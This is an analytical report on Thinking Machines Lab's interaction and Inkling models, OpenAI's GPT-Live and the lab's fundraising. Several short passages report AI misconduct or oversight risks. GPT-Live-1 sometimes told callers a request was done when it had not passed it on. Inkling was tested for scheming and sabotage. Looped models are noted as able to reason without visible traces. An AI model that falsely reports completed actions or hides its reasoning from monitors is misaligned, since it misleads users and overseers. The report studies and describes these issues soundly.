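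The two systems are most alike in how they handle timing. In both, the model that understands the words also determines when to speak, which Thinking Machines Lab had argued was the only way to get real interactivity. OpenAI hasn't published the length of GPT-Live's steps, so it isn't clear which system can react sooner. GPT-Live-1 can also mark where turns end, so developers can still use it in programs that depend on turns.

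OpenAI published a short sample program that shows how the results of background work get back to GPT-Live-1. When GPT-Live-1 hands over a question about software, the program sends the conversation so far to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and requests an answer in two short spoken sentences. It then adds the finished answer to the live session, where GPT-Live-1 can work it into what it is saying. Thinking Machines' background model returns its findings in pieces, so its interaction model could start reporting sooner, but it might have to take back something it has already said.

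In May, Goedecke doubted that a fast model would reliably recognise which questions to hand over, and there is now some evidence for that doubt. According to Diario TI, some developers found that GPT-Live-1 occasionally confirmed a request aloud without passing it to the background model. A caller could then hang up believing that a restaurant had booked a table when it had not. With version 1.1, developers can describe in ordinary language when the model should hand over a task. The lab's system divides the work in much the same way and may have the same fault, but outside users would need to test it to find out.

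### OpenAI's results

At launch, OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with Advanced Voice Mode. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-Live-1 scored 84.2 per cent with the background model reasoning at length, compared with 45.3 per cent for Advanced Voice Mode. On BrowseComp, which tests whether a system can find obscure facts on the web, GPT-Live-1 scored 75.2 per cent and Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.7 per cent.

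Most of this improvement came from GPT-5.5. OpenAI ran a test of telephone-company support tasks at several levels of reasoning, which gives some idea of how much. The Decoder's *ChatGPT can now listen and talk at the same time* gives the success rates in OpenAI's chart as about 65 per cent at the high setting, 37 per cent at the instant setting and 30 per cent for Advanced Voice Mode. With little background reasoning, GPT-Live solved only slightly more problems than Advanced Voice Mode, though it finished in about 225 seconds instead of 385.

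The launch figures on conversation itself came from human raters, who held matched conversations of five to ten minutes with the old and new systems. They preferred GPT-Live-1 in 75.7 per cent of cases and the mini version in 69.2 per cent. That is a clear improvement over an old product, but the figures do not measure how GPT-Live compares with a newer rival.

In September OpenAI reported a gain of 30 percentage points over GPT-Realtime-2.1 on "Full Duplex Bench", a result that looks easier to compare with the lab's. This is almost certainly the test series that the lab called FD-bench. OpenAI's descriptions match all three versions the lab had used and also cover pause handling, for which the lab had published no score.

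The lab's 77.8 on version 1.5 was 31 points above GPT-Realtime-2 at minimal reasoning. This would mean that GPT-Live-1 and the lab's model are about equal only if OpenAI's 30 points also refer to version 1.5, GPT-Realtime-2.1 scores about the same as GPT-Realtime-2, and both companies ran the test in the same way. OpenAI's headline claim is not enough to confirm any of these conditions. The results on spoken tasks are even harder to compare because they depend partly on the background model. OpenAI used one of its own models, Terra, at a low reasoning setting, while the lab used a model it had barely described.

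Speak, a language-teaching company and OpenAI customer, found in early trials that GPT-Live-1 interrupted learners almost 80 per cent less often than earlier turn-based systems. Another customer, whose product talks to medical patients, removed 23,000 lines of code after replacing its chain of components. OpenAI chose these examples, but they fit Thinking Machines Lab's argument that much of the harness exists to make up for a model that can't handle timing.

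### Safety findings

Thinking Machines Lab had largely left it to future research to work out how to screen a reply that the model is already speaking. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes a working solution, in which separate checks run on the user's speech and the model's output during the conversation. If the checks detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or cut off the reply, play a spoken safety message, show sources of help on the screen, or end the call.

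OpenAI also tested how safely the model responds. It used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, and a second set of prompts that it wrote to cover difficult cases and turned into speech. A higher score means safer replies:

| Subject | Advanced Voice Mode, users' prompts | GPT-Live-1, users' prompts | Advanced Voice Mode, synthetic prompts | GPT-Live-1, synthetic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
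| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

These figures are OpenAI's scores for the replies themselves. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, wrongly describes them as the rate at which GPT-Live flagged disallowed content. The comparison favours the new model, because OpenAI built the first set around cases that Advanced Voice Mode had not handled ideally and aimed the second at its existing models' likely weak areas. If two models are equally safe but make different mistakes, a test made from one model's mistakes will make the other look better.

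Even so, GPT-Live-1 did slightly worse on emotional reliance with real users' prompts. OpenAI notes that the fall is not statistically significant. It also explains that real conversations tend to be longer and more ambiguous than synthetic ones, and that some users keep trying to push the model towards unsafe replies. The Decoder worried about emotional reliance because heavy users of voice models are more prone to it and a more human-sounding voice will probably increase the risk. OpenAI told reporters that it was not presenting the new voice mode as a companion.

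The next version, GPT-Live-1.1, became the voice of ChatGPT for paying subscribers on 15 October. kv.by's *OpenAI представила ИИ-модель GPT-Live-1.1* reports that it and its smaller version did worse than their predecessors on sensitive content, mental health, emotional reliance and violence. OpenAI said it would look into the causes. But the version for developers improved in eight safety categories, according to Diario TI.

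OpenAI's internal safety group judged that neither GPT-Live model, working alone, could plausibly reach the "High" level for any of the most severe risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The voice models can't run code, and the company skipped the self-improvement tests because GPT-5.5 was already more capable. The judgement doesn't cover dangerous requests that GPT-Live passes to a stronger model. For those, OpenAI relies on the stronger model's own safeguards and on monitors that can end the call.

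### Why the timing doesn't show copying

The main ideas behind both systems were public well before May, so their similarity and the short interval of 58 days between them don't establish that OpenAI copied the lab. Kyutai introduced Moshi in 2024 as the first real-time full-duplex spoken language model. Moshi handles the user's voice and its own as two parallel streams of sound, so it has no turns to detect. In January 2026 Nvidia released PersonaPlex, an open-weight model built on Moshi. The lab had named both models in its post.

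Using a second model also has precedents. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni joined a "thinker" that generates text to a "talker" that produces speech, although Alibaba trained the two as one system. Engineers may also arrive at this design independently, as JoyAI-VL-Interaction's developers wrote that they had.

OpenAI's schedule also suggests that it started work before the preview. Willison had been using GPT-Live in the iPhone app for a few weeks before 8 July, so it was running by about June. OpenAI's testers had begun with a version that had no safety training, then did two more rounds of testing as the company added safeguards. If OpenAI had started after the preview, it would have had little more than a month to design and train a new kind of voice model and give it to testers. OpenAI hasn't said when the work began. It could have brought forward the launch or changed some features in response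 to the lab, but no public evidence shows that it did.

### What remained of the lab's claim to be different

GPT-Live strengthened the lab's technical argument and weakened its commercial position. By July OpenAI, the best-known of the companies the lab had criticised, agreed that interactivity belonged inside the model and had released such a model to a huge audience. More than 150 million people a week were already using ChatGPT's voice features, though that figure includes dictation as well as conversation. Semafor's prediction of a rival product had come true within two months.

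The launch also made some of the lab's comparisons out of date. GPT-Realtime-2 had almost entirely failed the lab's two tests of speaking at the right moment. OpenAI said GPT-Live had a better sense of time and could translate live, so it might do much better, but neither company appears to have published its score on those tests.

Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) described the launch as a step towards making voice the main way people use AI. Eleti expected people to manage long-running agents by talking to them, which is close to the professional use the lab had in mind.

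By autumn, other companies were competing for the same customers. In an Artificial Analysis voice ranking that Diario TI cited in November, GPT-Live-1 paired with GPT-6 Astra scored 83.2, behind Phonic 1 at 87.1 and xAI's Grok Voice 3.0 at 86.9, and ahead of Eleven Realtime Max at 77.3. A high rank doesn't show that a product is full-duplex. The comparison left out Google's Gemini Live, which *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* credits with continuous conversation and camera and screen sharing. However, the Gemini model that Thinking Machines tested in May handled interruptions much worse than the lab's own model.

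The lab's clearest remaining difference from OpenAI was live video. GPT-Live launched without video or screen sharing, so it could not count push-ups or detect slouching. It still had neither feature in November. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Is Retiring Two Voice Modes Dec. 11* (2026) reports that OpenAI will remove the older voice modes from ChatGPT's settings on 11 December but keep Advanced Voice running for video and screen sharing. Advanced Voice can use the camera, but it still waits for the user to finish speaking. OpenAI has promised to add video and screen sharing to GPT-Live but has given no date.

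## The Inkling models and the question of which model was the lab's first, July to November 2026

On 15 July 2026, a week after OpenAI launched GPT-Live, Thinking Machines Lab released its own open-weight model, Inkling. It takes in text, images and sound but answers only in text. It has 975 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active for each token. The lab wrote in its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that the model was "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". It recommended Inkling as a base for fine-tuning because the model handles several kinds of input, reasons in relatively few tokens and was available on Tinker from the day of its release.

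### How the lab trained Inkling

The lab disclosed more about Inkling's training than it had about TML-Interaction-Small's. It pre-trained Inkling, which has 41 billion active parameters, on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, sound and video. From these figures, outsiders can estimate that pre-training took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, using the usual rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter per token.

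SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the lab said it had developed Inkling in less than nine months. The lab therefore started no earlier than mid-October 2025, about when Tulloch left, and was probably already working on the model when investors were hesitating over a $50 billion valuation.

After pre-training, the lab taught the model to answer questions and use tools, starting with examples generated by other open-weight models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. This step took a small share of the computing. Most of the rest was used for reinforcement learning, in which Inkling made more than 30 million attempts at problems. The lab still described the model as trained from scratch, so its use of the phrase allows for some material from other companies' models.

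The Kimi data was slightly awkward for a model that many people welcomed as an American alternative to Chinese ones. Chinese models often avoid politically sensitive subjects, and a model trained on their answers could learn to do the same. The lab trained Inkling to answer directly on subjects that may be censored. The coding company Cognition tested the model and, according to the lab's summary, found strong resistance to censorship.

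Users can also set Inkling's reasoning effort. During reinforcement learning, the lab varied the effort level requested in the model's instructions and adjusted a penalty for each token it wrote. The lab did not publish its figures, but as an illustration, if a correct answer earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.1 points per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer that takes 2,000 tokens earns 0.8 points and one that takes 8,000 earns 0.2. With a penalty a tenth as large, they earn 0.98 and 0.92, so longer reasoning is more worthwhile when it raises the chance of a correct answer. Inkling's written reasoning also became terser during training and lost much of its grammar. The lab had not rewarded that style and attributed it to the pressure to save tokens.

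Two independent writers found gaps in the documentation. One of them, Willison (2026), wrote in *Inkling* that the lab's account of its data had "almost nothing of interest in it", and noted that the model card was much shorter than those of other American labs.

Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists only broad sources of training data: public material, data acquired from third parties and synthetic data. Raschka, who writes about language model design, examined an unusual feature of Inkling, which uses small operations in every layer to mix information between neighbouring tokens. The lab published no experiment that isolates their effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much they help.

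### The first scores and Inkling-Small

The testing company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one Intelligence Index. Inkling scored 41 in July, three points above Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the previous leader among American open-weight models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling, a 975B parameter model* accordingly placed Inkling ahead of other American labs' open models and behind China's.

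Its knowledge of facts was weaker. On a test that subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, Inkling scored 2, slightly better than Nemotron 3 Ultra's −1. Inkling answered 40 per cent of the questions correctly and about 38 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. The lab had trained it to say "I don't know" when it was unlikely to be right, but it still gave a wrong answer to 63 per cent of the questions it did not get right, which suggests that the training had only partly worked.

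The lab previewed a smaller model, Inkling-Small, on the same day and released its weights on 30 July. It has 276 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active, and *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported that it scored 40 on the index. The lab credited better pre-training data and methods for bringing it close to Inkling, which is more than three times its size. However, Inkling-Small recalled fewer facts and scored −9 on the test of right and wrong answers.

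### Which model was first?

News outlets called two different systems the lab's first model. In May, The Decoder wrote in a headline that the lab "ships its first model", referring to TML-Interaction-Small. In July, Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* used the description for Inkling, as did Ghaffary (2026) in *Murati’s Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, a Bloomberg article that Fortune also carried. The Decoder then counted Inkling-Small as the second in *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. That count makes Inkling the first and excludes the interaction model, a change The Decoder made without comment.

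Most of the disagreement disappears once "first" has a definite meaning:

| Meaning of "first" | What qualifies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| First product | Tinker | 1 October 2025 |
| First in-house model shown in public | TML-Interaction-Small | 11 May 2026 |
| First in-house model released for general use | Inkling | 15 July 2026 |
| First in-house open-weight model | Inkling | 15 July 2026 |

The Decoder was therefore right in May to write "first model" but wrong to write "ships", since nobody outside the lab could use the model. Ghaffary's headline includes the necessary qualification "for broad use", but the article's opening sentence leaves it out. Axios was right that Inkling was the first model the lab had released, though its headline would mislead a reader who had missed the preview. Artificial Analysis drew the distinction most clearly, calling the earlier models research previews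 and Inkling the lab's "first production language model release".

The lab has not published training dates for Inkling or the interaction model, so it is unclear which it trained first. It called Inkling its "first major training effort", yet it had shown the interaction model, which was also large and trained from scratch, two months earlier. The lab may have started Inkling first and finished it later, or it may not have counted the smaller interaction model as a major effort.

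### Giving away the weights and selling the fine-tuning

The lab released Inkling under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets companies use, change and sell the model without paying. Ghaffary reported that the lab did not aim to make money from Inkling itself. The lab's revenue came from Tinker, whose customers included the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. A free model can increase demand for a paid service that adapts it.

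Inkling's size helps this plan. The full version needs about two terabytes of GPU memory, or 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips or eight of its newer B300s, and even a compressed version needs 600 gigabytes. Few companies own that much hardware. A law firm that wants Inkling to write contracts in its style can download the weights for free, but will probably find it easier to pay to train the model through Tinker.

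As an example of why customers might pay, SiliconANGLE reported that a small model, after fine-tuning, scored 84.7 per cent on tests of financial reasoning and beat the most advanced proprietary models at less than a tenth of the cost. The lab also demonstrated Inkling fine-tuning itself to write without the letter "e", which the lab said prompting alone could not reliably achieve. Inkling wrote the examples and the test, ran the training job on Tinker and loaded the new weights.

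An in-house model also made the lab less dependent on other companies' models. Tinker had started with models from Meta and Alibaba, and by July, Ghaffary noted, Meta was turning towards models it could charge for. Chinese companies still released strong open models, but their popularity with American businesses was causing political concern in the United States. If either source became unavailable, customers could still fine-tune the lab's own model.

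The plan's weakness is that other companies can sell the same things. Together AI, Fireworks, Databricks and others offered access to Inkling from the start, and the lab helped outside developers support reinforcement learning on the model with free software. Tinker therefore has to win customers on price, convenience and the lab's knowledge of its own model. Tinker charges by the token for using Inkling as well as for training it, so SiliconANGLE's description of Tinker as an alternative to metered access is too simple. In July, Artificial Analysis listed prices of $1.87 per million input tokens and $4.68 per million output tokens for shorter contexts.

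Axios warned that later models might not be open, and noted that Murati was at OpenAI in 2019 when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 for fear of misuse. Thinking Machines soon explained how it would decide whether to release a model openly.

### Safety testing before release

A company can restrict or withdraw a model on its own servers if it discovers a danger, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published after the first two Inkling models were out, proposed widening access in stages. The lab might first give a model to selected testers and people who defend computer systems, then offer the public monitored access, and later release the weights. Fine-tuning through Tinker fits between the last two stages, because customers can change the model while the lab keeps the weights and can cut off anyone who misuses it.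 The lab would move to the next stage only when the evidence supported it, and might never release some weights.

The lab asked whether releasing the first two Inkling models would add material risk beyond that of open models people could already download. It ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including conversations about self-harm and eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Apollo Research tested for scheming and sabotage, and checked whether the model could detect that it was being evaluated.

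On FORTRESS, a test of requests about weapons and violence, Inkling refused 78 per cent of the harmful requests and answered 95.9 per cent of harmless ones that looked similar. The lab called these the strongest built-in safeguards of the open models it compared. But anyone with the weights can train a model to stop refusing, so refusals give little protection against a determined user. The lab also fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, and found them no more useful for weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models. This test was more informative because those versions were closer to what a malicious user would have.

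The lab concluded from all this that the releases were unlikely to add material risk, which seems reasonable for models well behind the leaders. But if every company compares its new model with what others have already released, a series of small steps can make open models much more dangerous without any one release failing the comparison. The lab acknowledged that its approach would have to change as its models neared the frontier. It promised a more detailed framework, but had not yet said what evidence would justify each stage or what would make it stop.

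The lab also hoped to reduce the problem by removing documents that contain dangerous biological knowledge before pre-training. Much of this knowledge consists of specific procedures and results that a model learns from particular documents, so a model trained without them may stay generally capable but not learn the dangerous material. Early experiments by other researchers support this idea, but the lab noted that a model with strong general reasoning might work out the missing information.

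### The second generation

The lab first applied the staged policy in full to Inkling 2 Small, which it announced on 5 November. The model has 594 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) offered the model through Tinker with closed weights and said the lab intended to release the weights the following week, once outside safety tests were complete. During that week, customers could fine-tune the model but not download the result. Unsloth's *Inkling* documentation dates the release to 12 November, so the lab kept to its schedule. A week leaves little time to deal with a serious finding, and the lab showed that it did not expect one by announcing the timetable in advance.

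Inkling 2 Mini followed on 20 November. It has 26.4 billion parameters, 3.4 billion active, and takes up about 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a good laptop. *Inkling 2 Mini runs on a laptop and built a flight sim* (Constantin, 2026) explains how the lab got more out of such a small model. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Inkling 2 Mini has 24 layers and sends each token through the middle 12 three times, which gives 48 steps of calculation without adding weights to store. In the lab's tests, a version without the loops cost 7.5 per cent less to train but needed 2.4 times as much computing in use to match the looped version.

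The lab pointed out that looping has a drawback for safety. Developers often read a model's written reasoning to see whether it is planning something it should not, and a looped model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

Artificial Analysis changed the tests in its index between July and November, so the two columns of scores below are not comparable with each other:

| Model | Released | Parameters, total and active | Input | Index score, July | Index score, November |
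|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 15 July | 975 billion, 41 billion | Text, images, sound | 41 | 12 |
| Inkling-Small | 30 July | 276 billion, 12 billion | Text, images, sound | 40 | 13 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November, weights 12 November | 594 billion, 17 billion | Text, images | – | 31 |
| Inkling 2 Mini | 20 November | 26.4 billion, 3.4 billion | Text, images | – | 20 |

The November figures for the first three models come from Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines*. Inkling had fallen behind other open models of similar size over those months. Artificial Analysis' *Inkling* gives a median of 23 for that group, nearly twice Inkling's score. Inkling 2 Small scored well above that median. Inkling 2 Mini seems to have overtaken the July flagship with less than a thirtieth of its parameters, provided that Artificial Analysis used the same version of the index for both. Constantin writes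 that Artificial Analysis found Inkling 2 Mini six times cheaper per task than a competing Qwen model.

### How the releases fit the preview

In its July announcement, the lab wrote that "a major goal" of Inkling's design was to serve as the background model in the lab's interaction system. This is the clearest link between Inkling and the May preview. The lab did not say that Inkling was already doing this, or whether an early version had been the undisclosed background model in May.

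Inkling also takes in sound and pictures the same way as TML-Interaction-Small, without large encoders. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes Inkling as reading sound in 100-millisecond chunks, two of which would fill one micro-turn. Inkling-Small has the same total and active parameter counts as TML-Interaction-Small, which suggests a shared design or perhaps a shared starting point. The lab has not confirmed either, and the finished models differ in that only TML-Interaction-Small can speak.

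Inkling's results suggest it could serve as a background model. On Audio MC, apparently short for the Audio MultiChallenge test in the May preview, it scored 56.6 per cent, compared with 43.4 for TML-Interaction-Small. Inkling was reasoning at nearly full effort, which would be too slow for live speech but suits background work.

The second generation fits less well. Inkling 2 Small does not accept audio, and The Tribune reported that the lab had not fully tuned it for conversation and listed wordiness among its faults. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling 2 Mini, Cutting-edge Performance for your Local Setup* (2026) lists only text and images as input for the smaller model. The lab trained Inkling 2 Small on hundreds of thousands of long programming tasks and advertised its gains in "long-horizon autonomous work", although in May it had criticized other companies for prioritizing that kind of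 work.

One reading is that the lab changed course. Both of its November models produce text and cannot process audio, and the lab promoted the larger one mainly for programming. It had shown results from a test in which models spend up to ten hours speeding up GPU programs. Inkling 2 Small solved 54 of the 69 problems on average, compared with 63 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the settings that Artificial Analysis tested, Inkling 2 Small took more than a minute to begin its answer, while Inkling-Small took less than 20 seconds. The lab also had commercial reasons for such a change, since Inkling had fallen behind other open models and coding scores are among the first things developers compare.

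Alternatively, the lab may be pursuing interactive and autonomous systems at once. Its founding statement objected to building "solely" autonomous systems, and in May the lab said it wanted to advance autonomous work too. An interaction system also needs a model that can work alone for several minutes, for example to write a program while the interaction model discusses it with the user. OpenAI's GPT-Live works this way when it passes software questions to Codex. Training a better coding agent would then improve the lab's interaction system, even if the agent never receives the user's speech.

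The missing audio is the main difficulty for this second reading. In July the lab wrote that interaction models require a background model "natively trained for broad multimodal capabilities". Murati had told Bloomberg a month earlier that people convey a great deal through silences and interruptions. An interaction model could send Inkling 2 Small a transcript, which would leave out most of what those convey. If a user says "fine, do it your way" in an irritated voice, a background model that receives only the words may take it as approval.

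On balance, the lab seems to have been pursuing two lines of work, with the autonomous one getting more of its public effort by November. It had written down Inkling's role in the interaction system only four months earlier, and it has not withdrawn that plan. The lab may have left sound out of Inkling 2 Small to finish a coding model sooner, and could restore it in a larger second-generation model. Constantin reports that the lab trained Inkling 2 Mini with material from a larger internal Inkling model, but the lab has not said whether that model can process audio.

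## The promised release and the new fundraising, as of December 2026

At the end of its May post, Thinking Machines Lab gave its release plans for TML-Interaction-Small. "In the coming months, we will open a limited research preview to collect feedback," it wrote, promising "a wider release later this year". The lab said its larger models were still too slow for live conversation, but it planned "to release larger models later this year". It gave no price, and no month for any of these steps.

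A "wider release" could mean selling access to developers, putting the model in an app or publishing its weights. Admitting a few thousand invited users would arguably count too. Murati seems to have been more definite at Bloomberg's conference in June. Observer, paraphrasing her, reported that she planned to release TML-Interaction-Small publicly later in the year.

### Whether anyone had access in May

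Outlets disagreed about who could use the model when the lab first showed it. TestingCatalog's *thinking machines announced new interaction voice models* said a limited group of researchers already had access to the preview. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the lab was limiting the interaction model and its background model to selected partners during the research preview. But VentureBeat wrote that not even businesses could use the models yet, and *Built-In Conversational Interactivity* listed the closed preview as still to come.

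The lab's own wording supports VentureBeat. The lab wrote that it "will open" a limited preview, so it had not yet opened one. The confusion probably arose because the lab used "research preview" both for the post and videos of 11 May and for the testing programme that would follow. Semafor's *Thinking Machines previews ‘interaction models’* reported that the models had "launched in research preview", which is true of the videos but could easily make a reader think that testers had access. SiliconANGLE may have been describing the later programme. The lab could have let a few partners try the model privately, but its post does not mention this.

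### The promises on 6 December

There was no known release of TML-Interaction-Small as of 6 December 2026, almost seven months after the preview. The lab still had 25 days before its year-end deadline for the wider release.

| What the lab promised | When | What was public by 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| A limited research preview | "In the coming months" | No announcement that it had opened |
| A wider release | "Later this year" | No access, price or developer interface |
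| Larger models | "Later this year" | No larger interaction model; Inkling, which is larger but cannot speak, came out in July |

The status of the limited preview is the hardest to judge. "In the coming months" sets no deadline, although seven months is longer than the phrase usually suggests. A few outsiders may have been using the model by December without the public knowing, since companies often ask early testers to keep quiet and the lab had offered model access to researchers who won its grants. A wider release would be much harder to miss, and the lab would have no reason to hide one.

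Whether the lab has kept its promise of larger models depends on what it meant. Inkling, which the lab released two months after the post, has more than three times as many parameters as TML-Interaction-Small, so it could count as a larger model in the literal sense. But the lab made the promise in a paragraph about making interaction models bigger, where it said it expected interactivity to improve with size. Most readers would have expected a larger model that could hold a conversation, and Inkling produces only text. Thinking Machines distinguished the two in July, writing that it had "previewed" its interactive system and was now "releasing" Inkling.

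A larger interaction model may also have to wait for faster hardware. If the lab built one on Inkling, it would have 41 billion active parameters instead of 12 billion and would need roughly 3.4 times as much computing for each token, but it would still have only 200 milliseconds for each micro-turn. Google reported in April that the lab's work ran twice as fast on its new machines as on the previous generation, but that speedup alone would not cover the difference. Better software or spreading the model over more chips could also help. The lab's next big increase in hardware is an Nvidia system. Nvidia said in March that it aimed to start installing it early in 2027, after the promised date.

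The lab has generally kept to its timetables. It published the weights of Inkling-Small 15 days after previewing the model, and those of Inkling 2 Small a week after announcing it, as planned. But publishing weights lets other people run a model on their own machines, whereas to offer live conversation as a service, the lab would have to reserve computing power for every connected user, even silent ones. It had also planned to collect feedback before the wider release. If the limited preview had not begun by 6 December, the lab had less than four weeks to do both.

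Thinking Machines Lab announced research grants eight days after the May post. The grants appear to be its only public step specifically for interaction models since the post. OpenAI, by contrast, had been selling its own full-duplex model to developers since September.

### From $1 billion to $5 billion

On 3 September The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions at Roughly $40 Billion* reported that the lab was back in talks with investors, seeking at least $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. The report relied on one person with knowledge of the fundraising. Accel, a seed investor, was in talks to lead the new round. A lead investor normally negotiates the price, and the others join on similar terms.

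The Information soon updated its report to put the amount at $5 billion to $6 billion and say that Nvidia would supply about half, as Dina (2026) explains in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*. By then TechCrunch had published the earlier figure of $1 billion, and Tech Funding News based an analysis on it a day after the update. That figure also remains in the headline of PYMNTS's *Thinking Machines Lab Seeks $1 Billion at $40 Billion Valuation*. New investors would get about 2.4 per cent of the company for $1 billion and about 11 per cent for $5 billion.

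The updated figures came from an investor. Amir Efrati, who reported the story, wrote on X that Andreessen Horowitz had told its own investors about the round. Venture capital firms invest money for pension funds, universities and other institutions, and report to them on how the investments are doing. Andreessen Horowitz led the seed round, so it was well placed to know about the talks. It also had a reason to present them favourably. The seed investors paid $2 billion for about a sixth of the lab, and at $40 billion a sixth would be worth about $6.7 billion on paper. (Their real share is probably smaller, because the lab has since issued shares to Nvidia and to employees.)

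On 6 September the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Thinking Machines Lab Миры Мурати ведёт переговоры о мегараунде инвестиций* (2026) that the investors, terms and date were still undecided. Nvidia was discussing an investment of about $2.5 billion. iXBT also noted that neither the lab nor the investors had announced a model, a developer interface or a research plan alongside the talks.

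By November the round seemed close to completion. *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported on 6 November that the lab was preparing to raise $5 billion at a $40 billion valuation. Three days later, iXBT's *Инвесторы удвоили ставку на Thinking Machines Lab* (2026) cited Business Insider for the same figures and said that the lab expected to close the round that month, with Accel leading. The article made clear that the investors had not yet committed their money, although its headline implied that they had. The lab and Accel declined to comment. iXBT did not mention Nvidia this time, so it is unclear whether Nvidia still planned to provide half the money.

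No one had reported by 6 December that the round had closed. A delay of a week or so past the end of November means little, because investors often need extra time for paperwork and companies do not always announce deals at once. The lab confirmed its seed round three weeks after Bloomberg reported it. But the lab's talks with investors the previous winter led to neither an announcement nor a deal.

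Стаценко also wrote that a third of the team had left. This probably refers to the founding team, which had already lost just under a third of its members by May, rather than to a new wave of departures. iXBT wrote that several leading engineers had left in recent months, without naming them or giving dates.

### The price compared with 2025

In November 2025 the lab had sought to raise about the same amount at a higher valuation. The Decoder reported that valuation as $50 billion, which the table treats as the pre-money figure.

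| | Seed round, July 2025 | Talks, November 2025 | Talks, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New money | $2 billion | Up to $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $10 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $12 billion | $55 billion | $45 billion |
| New investors' share | 16.7% | 9.1% | 11.1% |
| Price of 1 per cent | $120 million | $550 million | $450 million |
| Outcome | Completed | No deal | No closing reported by 6 December |

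The new price for each 1 per cent of the company is therefore about 18 per cent lower, despite the lab's progress. By autumn 2026 it had gained paying customers, released two models, presented a preview that attracted much attention and reached an agreement for a gigawatt of computing.

The comparison may make the lab's position look worse than it is. The $50 billion valuation was discussed in early talks, and no investor is known to have accepted it. The $40 billion valuation had a prospective lead investor when it was first reported, and it was still the reported figure two months later. If the round closes on those terms, the lab will have raised money at more than three times its seed valuation, after a winter in which it could not get a deal.

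The three investors named in connection with the talks (Accel, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz) had all backed the lab before. Existing shareholders gain on paper when a new round raises the price of their shares, so their agreement to a price is weaker evidence of the company's value than a new investor's would be. If Nvidia supplied $2.5 billion of a $5 billion round, it would get about 5.6 per cent of the company in addition to its earlier stake. Accel, unlike Nvidia, has no chips to sell to the lab, so its willingness to lead is better evidence than Nvidia's participation that the price was reasonable.

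### Revenue, and what the investors were buying

The lab still had no revenue in January 2026, as Veeravalli noted. A more recent figure for its annual revenue is more than $100 million, but it has no named source and the lab has not confirmed it. It is also unclear whether this is a full year's sales or one recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, as young companies often report. The second method could give a much higher figure for a company that started charging customers within the past year.

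If the lab does earn about $100 million a year, a $40 billion valuation is about 400 times its revenue. Investors would be paying mainly for what they expect the lab to build and sell later. Its current income comes from Tinker. TML-Interaction-Small had no announced price and presumably earned nothing.

Press accounts of the round mention Tinker and the open models much more than live conversation. iXBT's November article names Tinker as the lab's product, describes a recent update that improved its results on programming tasks, and does not mention interaction models. It predicts that investors will watch whether the lab can keep its staff and continue to develop Tinker for programming. Forkast interprets the September talks as an investment in infrastructure for open-weight models. It also argues that by both investing in AI labs and selling them chips, Nvidia is starting to determine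 which ones survive.

NVIDIA's statement in March fits this reading fairly well. NVIDIA said its partnership with the lab would support the training of frontier models and "platforms delivering customizable AI at scale", and would widen access to open models. That describes Tinker and Inkling well. But the lab had not yet shown its interaction model, so NVIDIA could hardly have advertised it. None of the prospective investors has publicly explained why it would pay this price.

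The timing suggests that the lab's own models mattered to investors. In the winter it had Tinker but no model of its own, and it could not complete a round. By September it had shown TML-Interaction-Small and released Inkling, and a lead investor was discussing $40 billion. Both models were evidence that the lab could train a large network from scratch, so the timing cannot show which one persuaded investors. Inkling is the stronger evidence because outsiders could download and test it, although investors may have seen private demonstrations of the interaction model.

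Investors were probably paying for a team that could train its own models and already had a way to sell them through Tinker. Interaction models made the lab easier to distinguish from other companies that offer open models and fine-tuning, and would add to its value if people turned out to want them. But little in the reports suggests that the price depended on when TML-Interaction-Small came out. The planned uses of the money listed by PYMNTS don't show whether it did, because the lab would need to train models, rent computers and hire in any case.

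Five billion dollars would also cover only a tenth of the cost of a gigawatt of capacity, based on the upper estimate by Nvidia's chief executive.

### The fall in AI shares

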